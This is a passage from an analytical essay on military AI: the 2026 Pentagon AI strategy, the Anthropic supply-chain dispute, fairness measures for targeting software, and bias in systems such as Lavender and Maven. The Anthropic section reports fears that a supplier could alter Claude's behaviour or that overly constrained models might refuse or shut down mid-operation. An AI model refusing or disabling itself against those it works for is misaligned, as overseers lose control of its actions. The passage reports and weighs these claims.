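The more serious weakness is that teams can often set the standard they are judged by. A team with a late project could set the limit at 6 per cent and report success. Blanchard and colleagues similarly criticise both American guides for leaving difficult ethical decisions to practitioners who may lack the expertise to make them. They also compare AI principles to constitutional principles, which are just as abstract and can conflict in the same way. Courts interpret a constitution and can rule against the government, but no comparable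 body decides whether an army has minimised bias.

Outside audits could partly fill that role. Blanchard and colleagues recommend them for suppliers, along with an institutional culture in which ethics is part of everyday work. Neither helps much if the institution's leaders no longer want the principles applied.

### The January 2026 memo and "equitable AI"

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense also calls itself, aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises the strategy and the two other memoranda coordinated with it.

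Several of Hegseth's orders affect the process that leads from a principle to a signed approval. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where "blockers" slow the department down, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a bias test that exists only in departmental guidance. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat lengthy tests on each version. Officials must report monthly on the speed of deployment for the main projects, but the unclassified text sets no measure of harm to civilians. Hegseth also tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

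A section on "responsible AI" bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It gives the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. It also calls for models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and gives the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI service contracts.

Hegseth was blunter in a speech at SpaceX in Texas three days later. "Gone are the days of equitable AI", he said, according to the department's report by Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

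The Defense Innovation Board had chosen the word "equitable" to avoid "fair". Hegseth grouped it with diversity programmes and social justice, although the equitable principle mentions neither. His new standard of truthfulness could still justify some of the same tests, since labelling a baker's van a military truck is a false answer. But a department that cares only about truthfulness can be satisfied with good average accuracy, while the equitable principle gave testers a reason to check accuracy in the town separately.

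The department's main reason for the change is speed. Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that procedures from an earlier era slow the United States down. He also argues that social aims "constrain and confuse" the use of AI, and that the law is the right limit on how the armed forces use it. These arguments have some force, because a slow approval process can leave soldiers with worse equipment, and elected governments have a better claim than software companies to decide which lawful operations to carry out.

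Critics doubt that legality is enough. The news site Defense One warned in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) that commanders might interpret the remaining standards on human control differently or ignore them. One critic quoted by Common Dreams called the "all lawful purposes" standard "cold comfort" when Pentagon leaders had sidelined career military lawyers. A lawful-use rule depends heavily on these lawyers because someone has to decide what is unlawful before an attack. Dalton, a critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, thought 90 days was unrealistic for a problem as hard as measuring objectivity. Dalton also asked who would be responsible if AI trained on intelligence data were misused: the agency that produced the data, the office that released it, or the contractor using it.

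### Whether the 2020 principles still stand

The Department of Defense does not appear to have formally withdrawn the five principles it adopted in February 2020. The January memo does not mention them, but it orders the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo. This could change the principles or leave them without effect, without a public repeal. Defense One noted that the strategy also did not explicitly rescind the department's policy on human control of autonomous weapons.

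In 2025, a Department of Defense instruction on public affairs still relied on the 2020 memorandum when it told staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A US Senate bill defines the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so later revisions to the principles would not change the bill's definition.

Fairness and human responsibility have fared differently since. Hegseth rejected "equitable AI" by name. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a presidential memorandum, describes accountability as a "central pillar," with commanders and agency heads still answerable for meeting their obligations. This kind of accountability is compatible with rapid deployment because it identifies who answers for a mistake without requiring anyone to run the test that might have prevented it.

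### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The "any lawful use" rule led to a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Most of the known facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

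In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

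Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. In March the department formally designated the company a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The department's case rested on control during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He later added that its leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical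 system.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. She also found no support in the record for the fear of sabotage. Once the department has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the department and cloud providers test each new model before deployment. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

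The federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the designation under the other law, took the opposite view on 25 September. It held by two votes to one that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

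On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar Claude's use in defence work.

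The courts were deciding questions about procurement and free speech, but the dispute also concerned who sets a system's values. A supplier can influence those values through training, safeguards that intervene during use, and contract terms. In the version of Claude for national security users, the safeguard could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The two prohibitions were in the contract alone, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The department therefore already had practical control over how it used each model. The appeals court's concern about Claude's design applies to the training, which Anthropic controlled. That concern is reasonable in principle, because tests may miss a tendency that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every company that trains a model the department cannot fully inspect, including those that accept "any lawful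 use".

Both the department and Anthropic had a credible claim to decide. The department answers to an elected president and has to fight the war, and a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception. Anthropic knew more about how its models fail. Its limit on autonomous warfare was also stricter than US policy, which does not require a person to approve each attack. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is so, they may have disagreed less about which weapons to build than about whether a supplier could hold the department to that position.

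### The cost of restraint against rivals

According to the argument from competition, an army that restrains itself while its rivals do not will lose battles, and perhaps the war, because every test and approval takes time. If an enemy's software can find a rocket launcher in two minutes and the army's own process takes ten, the enemy fires first. Hegseth makes the general point in his memo, writing that "speed wins".

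Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters, and its refusal did not stop the department from buying AI elsewhere. Hegseth had announced in January that the Pentagon would add Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to its AI platform, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One supplier's refusal can do little to limit an army while competitors are willing to take its place.

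The argument is weaker against requirements that measure whether a weapon works. An army that uses the failed classifier in towns will waste bombs on bakers' vans and make enemies of the people who live there. Hegseth's memo proposes learning from field experiments, with feedback within days. This is a sensible way to improve planning software, but with a targeting system, the errors that provide the feedback may kill a family.

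Restraint can also bring military benefits through alliances. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a country borrowing an ally's AI system will probably want assurances that the system is ethical and lawful. An army that has kept no test records will struggle to give those assurances.

Another reply is that rivals can make the same argument. If each side drops its checks because it expects the other to do so, both will have less reliable weapons and neither will gain a lasting lead. Agreed limits would avoid this, but the UN talks have not produced a treaty, and a government cannot easily verify what software its rival uses. The law of war already requires some unilateral restraint, because it binds an army even when its enemy breaks it.

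Restraint can still put armed forces at a disadvantage. A warship under missile attack could be sunk if a person had to approve every shot. Testing the classifier on footage of towns, by contrast, might delay it by a few weeks. A rival that skipped the test would have its weapon those few weeks sooner, but the weapon would mistake one civilian vehicle in twenty for a military truck.

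## What fairness can mean when people are targeted

The test of the vehicle classifier compared one kind of error across three settings. When software flags people, engineers can compare groups in several ways. A system that treats two groups equally by one measure may treat them very unequally by another.

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguish two senses of "bias". One is neutral, as when a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London, and the other means treating some groups unfairly. Some researchers use unfairness to distinguish bias from ordinary unreliability. An army can deal with unreliability by reducing errors, but to deal with unfairness it also has to ask who suffers the errors that remain.

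### Three measures of equal treatment

Suppose an army uses software to look for fighters among the men in an area, and the other men are all civilians. True positives (TP) are fighters the software flags, and false negatives (FN) are fighters it misses. False positives (FP) are civilians it flags, and true negatives (TN) are civilians it does not flag. Machine learning researchers use these four counts to define fairness in at least three ways.

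| Measure | What must be the same in each group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates (statistical parity) | Share of all men whom the system flags | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) |
| Equal error rates (error rate balance) | Share of civilians whom it wrongly flags, and share of fighters whom it misses | False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN); false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | Share of flagged men who really are fighters | TP / (TP + FP) |

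The difference between the last two became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both statements, because ProPublica had compared error rates while Northpointe had compared precision.

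### Two districts with different numbers of fighters

The same thing can happen to an army. In this invented example, the software finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians in each of two districts.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fighters | 500 | 100 |
| Fighters flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 190 | 198 |
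| Flag rate | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Precision | 70% | 31% |

The error rates are equal in A and B, so the system is fair by that measure. But a flagged man is probably a fighter in A and probably a civilian in B, because B has a fifth as many fighters for the software to find and slightly more civilians it could mistake for fighters.

Overall accuracy would conceal this. The software classifies about 98 per cent of the men in B correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would be right about 99 per cent of them. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the same warning about tests for rare cancers.

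To match A's precision in B while still finding 90 fighters, the army could allow only 38 wrong flags there, which would mean cutting the false positive rate from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Engineers could not normally do this just by raising the software's threshold for flagging someone, because it would then miss more fighters. They would need better evidence about the men in B, perhaps from longer observation or a second source of intelligence.

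### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that four quantities are tied together in any system that sorts people into two classes. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of the group who really are fighters, then:

False positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

In A, *p* is 0.05, so the first term is 1/19. In B, *p* is 0.01 and the first term is 1/99, about a fifth as large. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both districts, the false positive rate in B must be about a fifth of the rate in A. With COMPAS, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, and that gap was enough to make the error rates unequal wherever the ratings were equally precise.

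In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that among men in either district with a score of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent are fighters. Civilians in both districts should have the same average score, and so should fighters. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the districts have equal base rates, and it can come close only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgment as much as to software, so an army could not avoid it by replacing the software with human analysts.

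It does leave some room for choice. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a system can find the same share of positive cases in each group with the same precision, as long as the false positive rates differ. The repair described above for B does this. Alternatively, the army could equalise precision and false positive rates and let the share of fighters it finds differ. If it held both districts to 70 per cent precision and a 0.4 per cent false positive rate, it would find only about 86 of the 500 fighters in A. Any complaint about this would come from the people whom the missed fighters went on to attack, not from the fighters themselves.

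### Which equality matters in war

Equal flag rates make little sense for targeting, because the districts contain different numbers of fighters. To match the 640 flags in A, the software would have to flag 352 more men in B, and at least 342 of them would be civilians. Chouldechova sets this measure aside for predicting crime too, though it can suit hiring or admissions.

An unexplained difference in flag rates can still be worth investigating. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), a study of how language models classify violence in West Africa, uses this measure to check whether models label one group's violence as "battle" more often than another's. The measure doesn't account for which events were actually battles, so the study also compares error rates, including how often a model mislabels violence against civilians as a battle.

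The two error rates have different moral weight in war, because civilians can reasonably ask why they run a greater risk of a mistaken attack than civilians elsewhere, but fighters have no reasonable claim to be missed as often as other fighters. In the example, all civilians run the same 2 per cent risk of being wrongly flagged, which counts in the system's favour.

Precision matters more to whoever acts on a flag. If a flag only tells an analyst to watch a man for another hour, precision of 31 per cent may be acceptable. If an autonomous weapon attacks everyone it flags, it will attack 198 civilians in B to reach 90 fighters, more than two for each fighter. In A it will attack fewer than one civilian for every two fighters. Because these civilians would be targets rather than bystanders, the legal question is mainly whether the army did everything feasible to verify who they were. *Data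 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also matches the measure to the decision in civilian life, suggesting that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. There is a case against requiring them even for attacks, because an army that applied the same standard of evidence to everyone could still have unequal rates. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, half of one group and 30 per cent of another have the trait that a calibrated score predicts, and the system flags everyone whose score is above 50 per cent. Its precision is similar in the two groups, at 73.1 and 68.5 per cent, but it wrongly flags 26.7 per cent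 of the people without the trait in the first group and only 9.3 per cent in the second.

A civilian in the first group might object to a common standard that makes innocent people there nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those in the second group. The objection is especially strong in war, where people often cannot choose whether fighters live next door. But if the army corrected the imbalance by requiring stronger evidence in the first group, it would spare some people there while attacking people in the second group on the same evidence, so neither policy treats everyone alike in every respect.

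### Fairness to individuals and to groups

Suppose two men, one in each district, behave identically and the software flags both. Treating similar people similarly seems to require the same response to both, but the flag is much weaker evidence against the man in B because so few men there are fighters. To be as confident about him as about the man in A, the army would need evidence about five times as strong.

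Whether the men are similar depends on whether living in different districts counts as a relevant difference. If the army ignores where they live, it will make far more mistakes among the men it flags in B. If it considers where they live, it will suspect the man in A more because of what his neighbours do. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that somebody has to choose what makes people similar, and that this choice can carry past unfairness into the new system. It recommends checking fairness to individuals and fairness to groups together.

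Under the law of war, an army owes its duty to individuals. A civilian does not lose protection because many neighbours are fighters, and wrongly killing someone in A is no less serious because the army made an equal number of mistakes in B. On this view, group comparisons matter because they can reveal how an army treats individuals. A man who is wrongly flagged cannot tell from his own case whether he was unlucky or the software makes the same mistake about everyone like him, but ten thousand records might show which it was.

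The results depend on how testers draw the groups. Suppose 900 of the civilians in B are herders who carry rifles to protect their animals, and they account for 108 of the 198 wrong flags. The software then wrongly flags 12 per cent of herders and only 1 per cent of the other civilians. A comparison between A and B would miss this, because the average in B is still 2 per cent. Testers could divide the herders further, by age or language, but eventually each group would be too small for a reliable test. Testers therefore need some knowledge of local life to choose which comparisons to make.

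We also have a reason to care about groups for their own sake. If nearly all the herders belong to one ethnic minority, mistaken strikes could make the whole minority, including people the software never flags, afraid to work or travel. An account based only on each person's own risk would leave out much of that harm.

### Whether the ban on adverse distinction covers targeting

The law of war already forbids "adverse distinction", which means treating people worse on grounds such as race, religion, sex or political opinion. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes four conditions for an unlawful distinction: someone is treated unfavourably, other people in a relevantly similar situation are not, the difference in treatment is based on an identifiable status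 or characteristic, and it has no objective and reasonable justification.

The last condition is why an army may treat fighters and civilians differently. The ICRC's example of a lawful difference in treatment is caring for the most severely wounded patients first. Discrimination need not be deliberate. SIPRI's examples include a prison camp that serves every prisoner the same meals, disregarding some prisoners' religious dietary rules.

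The herders could make a plausible case under these conditions. A mistaken flag exposes them to attack, other civilians are in a similar position, and the error is linked to their occupation and, indirectly, their ethnicity. The army would argue that carrying a rifle is an objective reason for suspicion, but that argument would become much weaker once the army's own tests showed that most of the wrong flags in B were of herders.

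The rule certainly protects people under an army's control, such as prisoners, but it is unclear whether it also applies to attacks. SIPRI reports that some states and legal experts think it covers targeting, and that several military manuals, including French and Canadian ones, recognise a rule on adverse distinction. But the part of the First Additional Protocol that regulates methods of warfare does not expressly mention it. Most states have not taken a clear position.

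Proof would be difficult even if they all agreed that it applied. A court would need to compare similar attacks on different groups, including the military advantage commanders expected from each, but armies rarely publish that information.

Even with this uncertainty, armies cannot ignore unequal errors. They must take constant care to spare civilians, and Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that this means considering the diversity of the whole population so that every group receives equal protection. According to SIPRI, a negligent failure to take reasonable precautions may be enough for a violation, even without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. An army that had the herders' error rate in a test report and did nothing would find it hard to defend its conduct.

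The ban would still let the herders' lawyers ask the army to justify the difference between 12 per cent and 1 per cent. Without it, they would have to rely on showing that the army's precautions were inadequate.

Fairness could also cover people the software misses. SIPRI's example is a decision support system that systematically overlooks a minority when it estimates how many civilians are near a target. The commander may then approve a strike that would have looked excessive with a correct count. None of the three measures in the districts example would detect this, because they all concern who appears on the target list. Testers would also need to compare, for each group, the share of civilians present whom the software fails to count.

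### Equality by making one group worse off

An army can also achieve equality by harming people in one district without helping anyone in the other. If it relaxed the system in A so that it flagged 990 civilians instead of 190 while still finding 450 fighters, precision would be 31 per cent in both districts, but 800 more civilians in A would be in danger.

Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many methods for making machine learning fair level down in practice, because they measure only the gap between groups and ignore how well each group fares. They object that levelling down harms people needlessly, shows a lack of equal concern for those affected and fails to help the disadvantaged groups that fairness research set out to help. They propose setting a minimum acceptable standard for every group and improving the system until each group reaches it.

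Withholding a weapon is levelling down only if whatever replaces it is worse, so their argument does not always apply to weapons. A patient generally benefits from a more accurate cancer test, so withholding it from one group until it works for another harms the first group. Civilians in district A, however, might be safer if the army withheld its targeting software from both districts. But they might be in greater danger if the army then used artillery, or if fighters it failed to find without the software attacked them.

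A natural reply to the problem is that armies should aim to reduce total harm, and that fairness should only constrain how they do it. This reply can be tested with two possible software updates, neither of which changes the number of fighters found.

| | Civilians wrongly flagged in A | Civilians wrongly flagged in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current software | 190 (2.0%) | 198 (2.0%) | 388 |
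| First update | 50 (0.5%) | 198 (2.0%) | 248 |
| Second update | 20 (0.2%) | 300 (3.0%) | 320 |

The army should install the first update, even though it replaces equal error rates with unequal ones, because it spares 140 civilians in A and rejecting it would help nobody in B. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks fairness requires equal error rates regardless of the consequences.

The second update also reduces total harm, but does so by putting 102 more civilians at risk in B. If fairness were only a tie-breaker between equally harmful options, the army would have to prefer this update to the current software. A firm limit of 2 per cent in every district would rule it out. So the reply is persuasive only if the constraint can block a reduction in total harm, and someone has to decide how large a reduction it can block. If the second update spared ten thousand civilians in A,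 insisting on the limit in B would be much harder to defend.

For attacks, the army would also need a minimum level of precision in each district, because the current software meets the limit on false positives in B even though most of the men it flags there are civilians. Neither limit requires equality, but together they would protect civilians from excessive risk and prevent attacks on people who are probably not fighters.

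Comparison between groups would still matter once those limits were met. Suppose that after the first update the engineers could spare another 40 civilians as easily in one district as in the other, and they chose A again because its residents supported the government. Even if every group were within the limits, the people of B could fairly complain that the army gave their lives less weight. The army should have to justify the choice, and political loyalty is not a good reason.

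### Fair errors and unjustified killing

A system can have equal error rates and high precision and still kill people whom nobody should kill. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this objection through satire. In it, a fictional company uses an algorithm to identify elderly people with few social connections, and sends drones to collect them and turn them into food. Auditors find that the algorithm selects 44.6 per cent of white men who are not transgender but at most a third of any other group. The engineers make the system fairer by collecting more data, after which it selects between 41 and 57 per cent of every group. No group's rate falls, so the fairer system selects far more people.

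In the satire's closing discussion, imagined critics point out that the company should not be killing the elderly at all. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a later satire on the same theme, describes a safety benchmark that "does not measure moral correctness" but is widely used.

Military targeting differs from the satire because most people think armies may sometimes kill enemy fighters, whereas no version of the company's business could be acceptable. The objection still applies to an army fighting an unjust war, if McMahan is right that its soldiers wrong the defenders they kill. Spreading errors equally among civilians would not justify killing those defenders.

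The fairness measures also cannot show whether an army has defined its targets correctly, because they compare the software's output with labels that people supply. Suppose officials label every employee of the enemy's local government a fighter, including teachers and nurses, and engineers build software that identifies these people without error in both districts. The software would satisfy all three measures as far as the base rates allowed. Its error rates and precision would both be equal across the districts, since perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility result, but the army would still be attacking civilians.

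Defenders of fairness can accept all this. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls algorithmic fairness necessary but insufficient, because fairness scores cannot replace judgments about which measure to use, whether the outcome is justified and what remedy people should receive. Chouldechova likewise describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Gabriel and Ghazavi treat biased systems as a failure to align technology with what society wants, a view that allows for other such failures.

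Fairness is necessary in the sense that an army must not expose any group to greater risk without a good reason. The herders have a legitimate complaint even when the war is just, the definition of a fighter is lawful and the software has a low overall error rate. But fairness does not always require a particular statistic to be equal across groups, as the first software update shows.

Keyes and colleagues also worry that auditors who help improve a harmful system make it look respectable. An army could similarly cite a successful bias test as evidence that its attacks were ethical. But refusing to test would not protect the herders, and the software's 12 per cent error rate for them gives the army a reason to stop using it to target people in their area. If a later version wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of every group, that reason would disappear, but the army would still need grounds for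 attacking each person on the list.

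## Where bias enters a targeting system and how it is tested

The army in the last example knows that its software wrongly flags 12 per cent of the herders in district B, but it doesn't know why. The developers may have had little footage of herders, officers may have labelled men with rifles as fighters, or the commander may have lowered the score at which the software flags someone. Each cause needs a different fix, and some of the causes lie outside the software.

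### From surveillance to a list of suspects

Unequal error can begin with what data an army collects and about whom. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if an army has watched one district more closely than others, its records may describe past targets accurately and still be skewed. Deleting ethnicity from the records doesn't solve this, because software can pick up other patterns that correlate with ethnicity.

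Old data cause errors too, mostly where people have moved or buildings have changed use. Human Rights Watch (2024) found files that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. Their population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza matched a ten-year-old census. The files resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked mobile phones to estimate how many people had left each block. Such a system would miss a family that stayed but whose phones had run out of power. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the files for.

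In Iran in 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary US military assessment, according to which American intelligence maps did not show the change and the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error rather than new technology, but better software using the same maps would probably have listed the school too.

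*Labels* can introduce errors even when the data are recent. Lavender, a tool the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, scored residents from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants. The military has acknowledged such a tool only in general terms, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Fortune (2024), summarising a press investigation based on Israeli intelligence sources, reported that the training data included some civil defence workers. If officers labelled these workers as militants, the software would have treated a rescue worker's contacts and phone habits as signs of militancy.

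Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabelled learning". Developers start with people the military already suspects and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the software searches the second group for people who resemble the first. The simplest version of the method assumes that the army has identified the same share of fighters everywhere, so that in any group:

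Estimated share who are fighters = share already identified as fighters / share of all fighters the army has identified

Suppose the army has identified a fifth of all fighters, and 4 per cent of the men who use a certain market are known fighters. The formula assumes that the army has also identified a fifth of the fighters at the market, so it estimates that 20 per cent of the men there are fighters. But if the army has watched the market so closely that it knows four-fifths of the fighters who go there, the true share is 5 per cent, a quarter of the estimate. It is not publicly known whether Lavender relied on this assumption.

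No sensor can observe membership of an armed group, so software relies on *proxies*, which are facts it can observe that stand in for membership. In a 2021 book, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggested using social contacts, sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In a war, people also change phones because they lose them and move because their street has been bombed, so these proxies may become less reliable as the fighting goes on. Bruun and Bo give the examples of prepaid phone cards, which migrant workers also use, and groups of armed men, who may be hunting or celebrating.

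Age and sex are weaker evidence still. Only one man in a hundred in district B is a fighter, so being a man there is almost no evidence of being a fighter. Yet Yuval Abraham reports in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that for many months, officers only had to check that a person flagged by Lavender was male. That check might catch cases where a woman is carrying the suspect's phone, but not those where the software has wrongly flagged a man.

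Finally, somebody must set the *threshold*, the score above which the software flags a person. Israeli officers reportedly chose Lavender's, and Abraham calls the choice arbitrary. Lowering the threshold can affect some groups much more than others. In district B, it might raise the share of herders wrongly flagged from 12 to 30 per cent, and the share of other civilians from 1 to 2 per cent. The list would gain 162 herders and 90 other civilians, although only one civilian in eleven is a herder. A commander under pressure to find more targets could cause this by lowering the threshold, without any change to the software.

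### When the place or the people change

A system can become biased when an army uses it somewhere new, as with the vehicle classifier trained mostly on desert footage. In an example from Blanchard and Bruun, software that learns what a protected building looks like from Western churches could fail to recognise places of worship elsewhere.

Project Maven, a US programme that detects objects in drone and satellite images, performs less well in snow, in dense foliage and against decoys, according to Airwars, which records civilian harm. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain that changes quickly with the weather. These findings concern physical conditions rather than groups of people, but people who live where the system performs poorly are more exposed to its mistakes.

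War also changes the makeup of a population. SIPRI cites research showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. Software trained on pre-war footage will therefore have been trained on too few examples of people in wheelchairs. It may also classify a deaf person as hostile for not responding to a warning.

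### Why errors do not return as data

Testing a targeting system for bias requires *ground truth*, an independent record of who was a fighter and who was not. An army rarely learns this about the people it attacks as clearly as a bank learns which borrowers failed to repay. In war, the attacker often writes the record, so it is not independent.

The Intercept (2019) reported that the US military classed a person killed in Somalia as a terrorist, although it apparently did not even consider that person "associated with" the armed group al Shabaab. Such records can hide most of a system's mistakes. Suppose an army kills 100 men flagged by its software, of whom 70 are fighters and 30 are civilians. If investigators confirm only five of the civilians and count the other 25 as fighters, the software's precision appears to be 95 per cent instead of 70. If engineers then retrain the software on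 these records, they will be using 25 civilians as examples of fighters. If most of those civilians were herders, the next version will be even more likely to flag herders.

A disputed American attack in Syria shows how hard it can be to establish what happened. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's output would pass a test of object detection because the vehicle was there, but if the survivor is right, the fatal mistake was about who was inside.

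Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a good reason to doubt claims that AI has already made American targeting more humane, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise. President Trump had reportedly loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia nine months earlier, and Lawfare reports that special operators there found the early software useless and disconnected it. The number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified, so outsiders can't make a better comparison there either.

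### What bias means for the three rules of attack

For the SIPRI report, Bruun and Bo examined these problems through interviews and a workshop with 15 experts in Stockholm in February 2025, where participants discussed hypothetical attacks. Bruun and Bo conclude that bias can harm civilians by making software mistake them for targets or overlook them.

Mistaken targets raise the issue of distinction. Experts at the workshop compared munitions that search for weapons depots, which are military by nature, with munitions that search for temporary command posts, which are military only because of how people use them. A command post may look like any other house, so the software has to classify it by the activity around it and might mistake a religious gathering for a military one. They disagreed about how specific a target profile must be. Some thought the law requires a judgment about each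 person or object in context, while others thought it leaves armies broad discretion. Bruun and Bo argue that an unreasonable criterion falls outside that discretion if its errors are systematic and foreseeable.

Surrender is an especially hard case. One hypothetical munition would spare anyone who raised both arms, but people surrender differently across cultures, and there are few recordings for software to learn from. The participants broadly agreed that an autonomous weapon could not lawfully attack people unless it was designed to recognise local ways of surrendering.

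Uncounted civilians, like the minority in the earlier example, matter for proportionality. But the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have foreseen, so a commander who had no reason to doubt the count might not have broken the proportionality rule.

Precautions therefore matter most in Bruun and Bo's analysis. The duty to take precautions covers what an army did before the attack, and arguably extends to how developers chose the training data. An army could be at fault for never testing its software on wheelchair users. Bruun and Bo argue that an officer who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or verifying the target also breaches the duty to take precautions, rather than the rule of distinction. States have not yet settled how much testing the duty requires.

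Bruun and Bo also claim that bias takes subtler forms than policy debates suggest. Diplomats mostly mention race and gender, but software may also misjudge people more often because of their disability, age, class, language or culture. The claim is plausible. The software could single out the herders, for example, without any data on ethnicity. But hypothetical cases and expert opinion can show only how such errors might arise, not how often they do.

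### A submarine, a camp and a town

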